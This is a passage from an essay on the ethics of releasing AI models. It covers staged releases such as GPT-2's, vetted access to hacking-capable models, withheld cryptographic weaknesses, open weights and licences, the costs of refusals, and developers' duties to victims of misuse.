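Whether there is a proportionate reason separates the options best, provided that the committee compares each option with the next best one. If it considers a release in isolation, almost any release will pass, since somebody can always list diseases that AI might help to cure. Anderljung and Hazell offer a way of making the comparison. They score a restriction, such as a filter or an identity check, by multiplying two ratios:

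Score = (harm from misuse ÷ value of honest use) × (share of misuse prevented ÷ share of honest use prevented)

A score above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than benefit. Suppose a chatbot is worth $10 million a year to its honest users, and swindlers use it to steal $500,000 a year. Closing the service would end all the fraud and all the honest use, so it scores 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. It would destroy twenty times as much value as it saved. A filter that stops 60% of the fraud and 0.5% of the honest use scores 0.05 × 120, or 6. If half the swindlers it stops go to another company, the score falls to 3.

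Nobody has figures this neat, and Grisez would have objected to measuring a pensioner's savings and a student's convenience in the same unit. The calculation also ignores who gains and who loses. But it does show why a precise restriction, such as a filter, can be worthwhile even when nearly all users are honest, although their honesty is a good argument against closing the service altogether.

### GPT-2 and the value of waiting

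When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, it could still reverse that decision, which it could not have done after publishing everything. Other people could study the smaller versions and prepare before OpenAI published the largest one that November.

Anderljung and Hazell describe an instructive misuse of GPT-2, in which a Harvard student used the model in 2019 to write 1,001 responses to Idaho's request for comments on its Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them that GPT-2 had written them. Partly as a result, the US government's website for public comments now has security measures such as CAPTCHAs, small tests meant to keep out automated users.

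Developers hope a gradual release will work like this, with somebody finding a misuse while it is still fairly harmless and the people exposed to it having time to prepare a defence. But the officials found out only because the student told them, and a lobbyist with the same idea would have kept quiet. A few months without reported misuse are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 should be judged by what the company could have expected in February 2019, not by how weak the model looks now. The nine-month delay also did researchers fairly little harm. A better criticism applies to staged releases in general. Unless the developer decides beforehand what finding would make it cancel the next stage, staging may only delay publication.

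### Vetted access to hacking models

A program's owner and an attacker may both ask a model to find the program's vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of such a request, and acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered legitimate work. Because the motive can't be determined from the request alone, OpenAI began checking who was making it in February 2026.

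According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), by April the company was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most trusted users could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit such models where it couldn't see how people used them, such as on another company's platform. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must verify their government ID and, since September, log in with a physical security key. Organisations must state on OpenAI's application form how they plan to use the access.

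Anthropic chose its users more narrowly. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). In June 2026 it announced about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

Vetting gives the developer much better answers to most of the six questions. The developer knows who its users are and can cut them off, and most of the benefit goes to people who repair software. The physical key also makes it harder for a thief to use a stolen account. The statement of planned use is probably the weakest part, because applicants can lie, but it gives the developer something to compare with what the user later does.

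A vetted customer also gets more help than an ordinary one. If a trusted security firm turned out to be selling break-ins, OpenAI would have contributed more to its crimes than the provider in Case C, because it had removed some of the refusals for that firm. OpenAI would still have a good defence if it had checked the firm properly and cut it off promptly.

The more serious objection is about who chooses. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* argues that Anthropic made itself the effective arbiter of who could use a strategically important technology. OpenAI says it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers clear, objective criteria. Published criteria are fairer than picking partners by hand, and a small firm in Lagos is more likely to meet them than to be invited to become a partner alongside Apple. But OpenAI still decides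 who gets access, because it writes the criteria.

Anthropic could reply that it had to start somewhere, and that repairing a flaw in Windows protects more people than repairing one in an obscure program. This is reasonable for a few months, but Willison (2026) quotes the company's prediction that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Once criminals can run an equally good model themselves, keeping Mythos Preview from a small company's engineers protects nobody and leaves those engineers worse off than the criminals. A company that restricts a model should say what would end the restriction, such as an open-weight model reaching the same score on an agreed test.

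Access restrictions start again with each new model. The notices collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that the company also restricted Mythos 5 and 5.1 to small groups of vetted organisations. Each restriction may be justified if the model is well ahead of what the public can get, but the favoured organisations will then always have better models than everyone else.

A developer can release a model widely while restricting its most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model, although the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and would at first give only trusted testers the strongest of those abilities. This approach keeps most of the model's value for ordinary users. But it depends heavily on how well the company can separate the dangerous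 abilities from the rest, at a time when, as Axios notes, OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*). One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

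In December it made the opposite choice. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then announced that the weaknesses exist but withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks of this kind.

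The difference between July and December is easy to defend. Publishing an attack on a scheme nobody relies on teaches cryptographers something without putting anyone at risk of theft. Publishing an attack on a scheme in daily use would be a close cause of any theft that followed, and it couldn't be undone, whereas the companies can publish a withheld attack whenever they like. If they had said nothing at all, banks and hospitals would have had less reason to move quickly to the newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

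Secrecy can also do irreversible harm. If another laboratory finds the same weaknesses, it can read people's messages for as long as they don't know exactly what to replace. Anthropic itself points out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from similar discoveries. This replaceability argument favors disclosing the weaknesses, but it is consistent with withholding the methods if rivals would need a year to find what they could learn from a published paper in an afternoon.

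Outsiders also can't check results that are kept secret. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that researchers with a complete attack can send their code to anyone who wants to see it work. The attack on HAWK is an example, and it takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler improvements need experts to confirm them. In December the public had neither the code nor a proof, and without the dates, outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say.

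Telling one government first also raises a question about cooperation. The National Security Agency, whose advice the companies urge everyone to follow, breaks codes as well as protecting them. A company that reports a weakness to the agency gives it a chance to read other people's messages until those people change their systems. The companies need not intend this, and it is hard to see how they could have organised a national defence without the government. They would have a stronger case if they had briefed several governments at the same time or if their statement had given a date for publishing the methods.

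### The case for publishing weights

Reversibility is a reason to keep weights private, but it doesn't settle the question. A developer that can cut off criminals can also cut off everyone else, and a government may force it to. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the restrictions ended after about three weeks. Washington cited national security and may have had good reasons, but a German hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it for those weeks through no fault of its own. No government could have withdrawn an open model from a hospital that had its own copy.

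The same independence helps people who defend computers. With open weights, a volunteer who maintains a small program doesn't have to persuade an AI company that he is trustworthy, and a bank can have a model search its confidential code without sending it to anyone.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that closed models concentrate power, because the developer alone decides what the model can produce for everyone who uses it. People who disagree with the developer of an open model can change their copies. Open models also help scientists who simulate human behavior, including abuse, which the safeguards on most closed models would suppress. Companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. When thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw can affect them all, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws did with widely used computer processors.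 Products built on open models may be less alike because open models are easier to adapt.

These benefits have limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues point out. Several kinds of research need training data as well as weights, and developers of open models generally can't learn from their users' conversations as hosts can.

Seger and colleagues agree that open publication has done more good than harm for most software and most AI so far, but they argue that the reverse may be true for some very capable models, at least at first. Open-source software is safer than one might expect because many people look for its flaws and somebody can usually repair them. Flaws in a model take longer to study and are often harder to repair, and a criminal won't install the repairs. Seger and colleagues would pursue the benefits of open publication in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors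 special access.

Those alternatives answer the argument from research fairly well, because a company can give selected scientists a model without filters. They do much less to address the concern about gatekeepers, since somebody still has to select the scientists.

### Whether openness earns an exemption

David Atkinson used to be a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes open models. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he argues that the benefits of openness are too uncertain to exempt anyone from the legal and ethical standards that bind other developers. He mostly discusses copyright and privacy, but he also argues that developers who publish a model can't excuse its misuse by saying it is now too difficult to control, because difficulty is no defence to breaking the law.

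Atkinson also doubts that openness does much to weaken the big companies. The creator of Books3, a free collection of books for training models, hoped it would let small companies compete. Atkinson observes that a handful of rich companies still dominated the field nearly five years after it appeared, and that large companies often use open software against one another, as Google did with Android against Apple. These examples show that openness doesn't guarantee competition, but it may still help. Even if the same companies stay dominant, customers have some protection against high prices when they can switch to an open model that is only slightly behind the best closed ones.

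Atkinson compares people who want to fix the harms of open models with more open research to firefighters selling flamethrowers. He also rejects the claim that a release adds no new risk, likening it to a chemical company excusing its pollution because others have already polluted the water. This comparison works against a careless version of the claim. But the company's waste makes the water dirtier, so an honest study of marginal risk would count against the company, while it might not count against a model that adds no risk beyond that of models already public.

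His central principle seems right, and it allows a good deal of open publication. If a committee asks the same six questions about every release, an open model weaker than those already available will pass quite easily, and a hosted model with strong hacking skills and no monitoring will fail. Even Atkinson would let an institution publish a model on any terms it likes if the model's training material raises no legal problem. For other models, he proposes an exemption only for nonprofits whose main purpose is research. They would have to release their work for non-commercial use, under licences that bind later versions to the same terms, and admit only verified researchers, a restriction that most people wouldn't call open.

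Atkinson also asks why developers insist on licences that permit everything. He thinks this insistence suggests complete indifference to how people use the models. RAIL licences forbid certain uses. Ai2 devised one called ImpACT, which required users to report the risks of what they were doing and allowed Ai2 to publish the names of those who misused its work. Atkinson doubts that many researchers would give up a good model because they couldn't use it for military or commercial purposes.

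A licence mostly restrains people who care about licences. Someone prepared to blackmail a colleague with a fake picture will not worry about breach of contract. As Kapoor and colleagues note, developers struggle to enforce such terms and malicious users can easily ignore them. Restricting who may have the weights works little better. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants in 2023, and they soon leaked. A licence can still keep a respectable company from building a surveillance product, and it gives a website a clear ground for removing an altered model. It is therefore worth having in Case B, but the developer can't count it as a safeguard against the people who make the pictures.

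### Who pays when a company refuses

Refusals mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A swindler stopped by a filter can often try another model, while an honest security researcher may lose a day's work and never learn why. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that the best security tools have long been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and that the volunteers whose software underpins most critical infrastructure have had to manage alone. The foundation is one of Anthropic's partners, so it has an interest in praising the programme, but the complaint predates it and seems fair.

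The company can take on part of this burden. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the page for its cyber-defence business, offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Credits cost a company less than their face value and may win it customers. They don't help someone who failed the identity check, who would benefit more from a quick appeal to a human.

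Too few refusals also cause harm, mostly to victims who have no account with the company and so can't complain by taking their business elsewhere. A committee that listens only to the company's customers will therefore hear a lot about excessive refusals and very little about fraud.

Closing a customer's account needs more care than refusing a request, because it may stop a whole business. The provider in Case C could first block only the requests that look like attacks and ask for an explanation and the clients' written permission. If the customer produces the permission, the provider has delayed an honest firm by a few hours. If the customer offers excuses, the provider should close the account. It can't fully explain why it flagged the activity, since, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, people evade detection more easily when they know how it works. But it can say what kind of activity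 it objects to and have someone who didn't make the decision review it.

### What a developer owes after misuse

Once a provider learns of a fraud, it should stop helping, keep the records that investigators may need and, where it can identify the victims, warn them. The provider in Case A has these duties even though it wasn't to blame for the fraud, because it may be the only company that can see which other banks the man has been imitating. Privacy is a weaker objection here than it was to reporting people for disturbing conversations, because this case involves a particular crime and suspect.

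It is less clear whether the provider owes the pensioners money. Anderljung and Hazell describe an American law that lets cardholders challenge any unauthorised charge above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. They add that online marketplaces often refund customers who were cheated, even where no law requires it. Both arrangements spread a loss that would ruin one person, and neither depends on anyone being to blame. But card companies and marketplaces are compensating their own customers, and they can see the payment in question. A chatbot provider would have to take a stranger's word that its chatbot, and not another company's, wrote the letter used to empty her account. A fund that all the large providers paid into would avoid that difficulty, but it would also make careful companies pay for the failures of careless ones.

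The provider in Case C does not face this problem. It helped a particular customer after repeated warnings, and its records show which computers he attacked. It should therefore tell the owners at once and pay a substantial part of their losses. If the customer has disappeared, it may reasonably have to pay the full amount.

The developer in Case B can't withdraw its model, but it can still help the people in the pictures. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could build software that recognises which model made a picture, even for open models, and keep it on their own computers so that abusers can't practise evading it. Websites could then find the pictures and remove them faster. The developer could pay for this, and for the lawyers and helplines that victims need. It should also have built the detector before it published the model, because pictures that circulated before the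 detector was ready may still be on people's phones.
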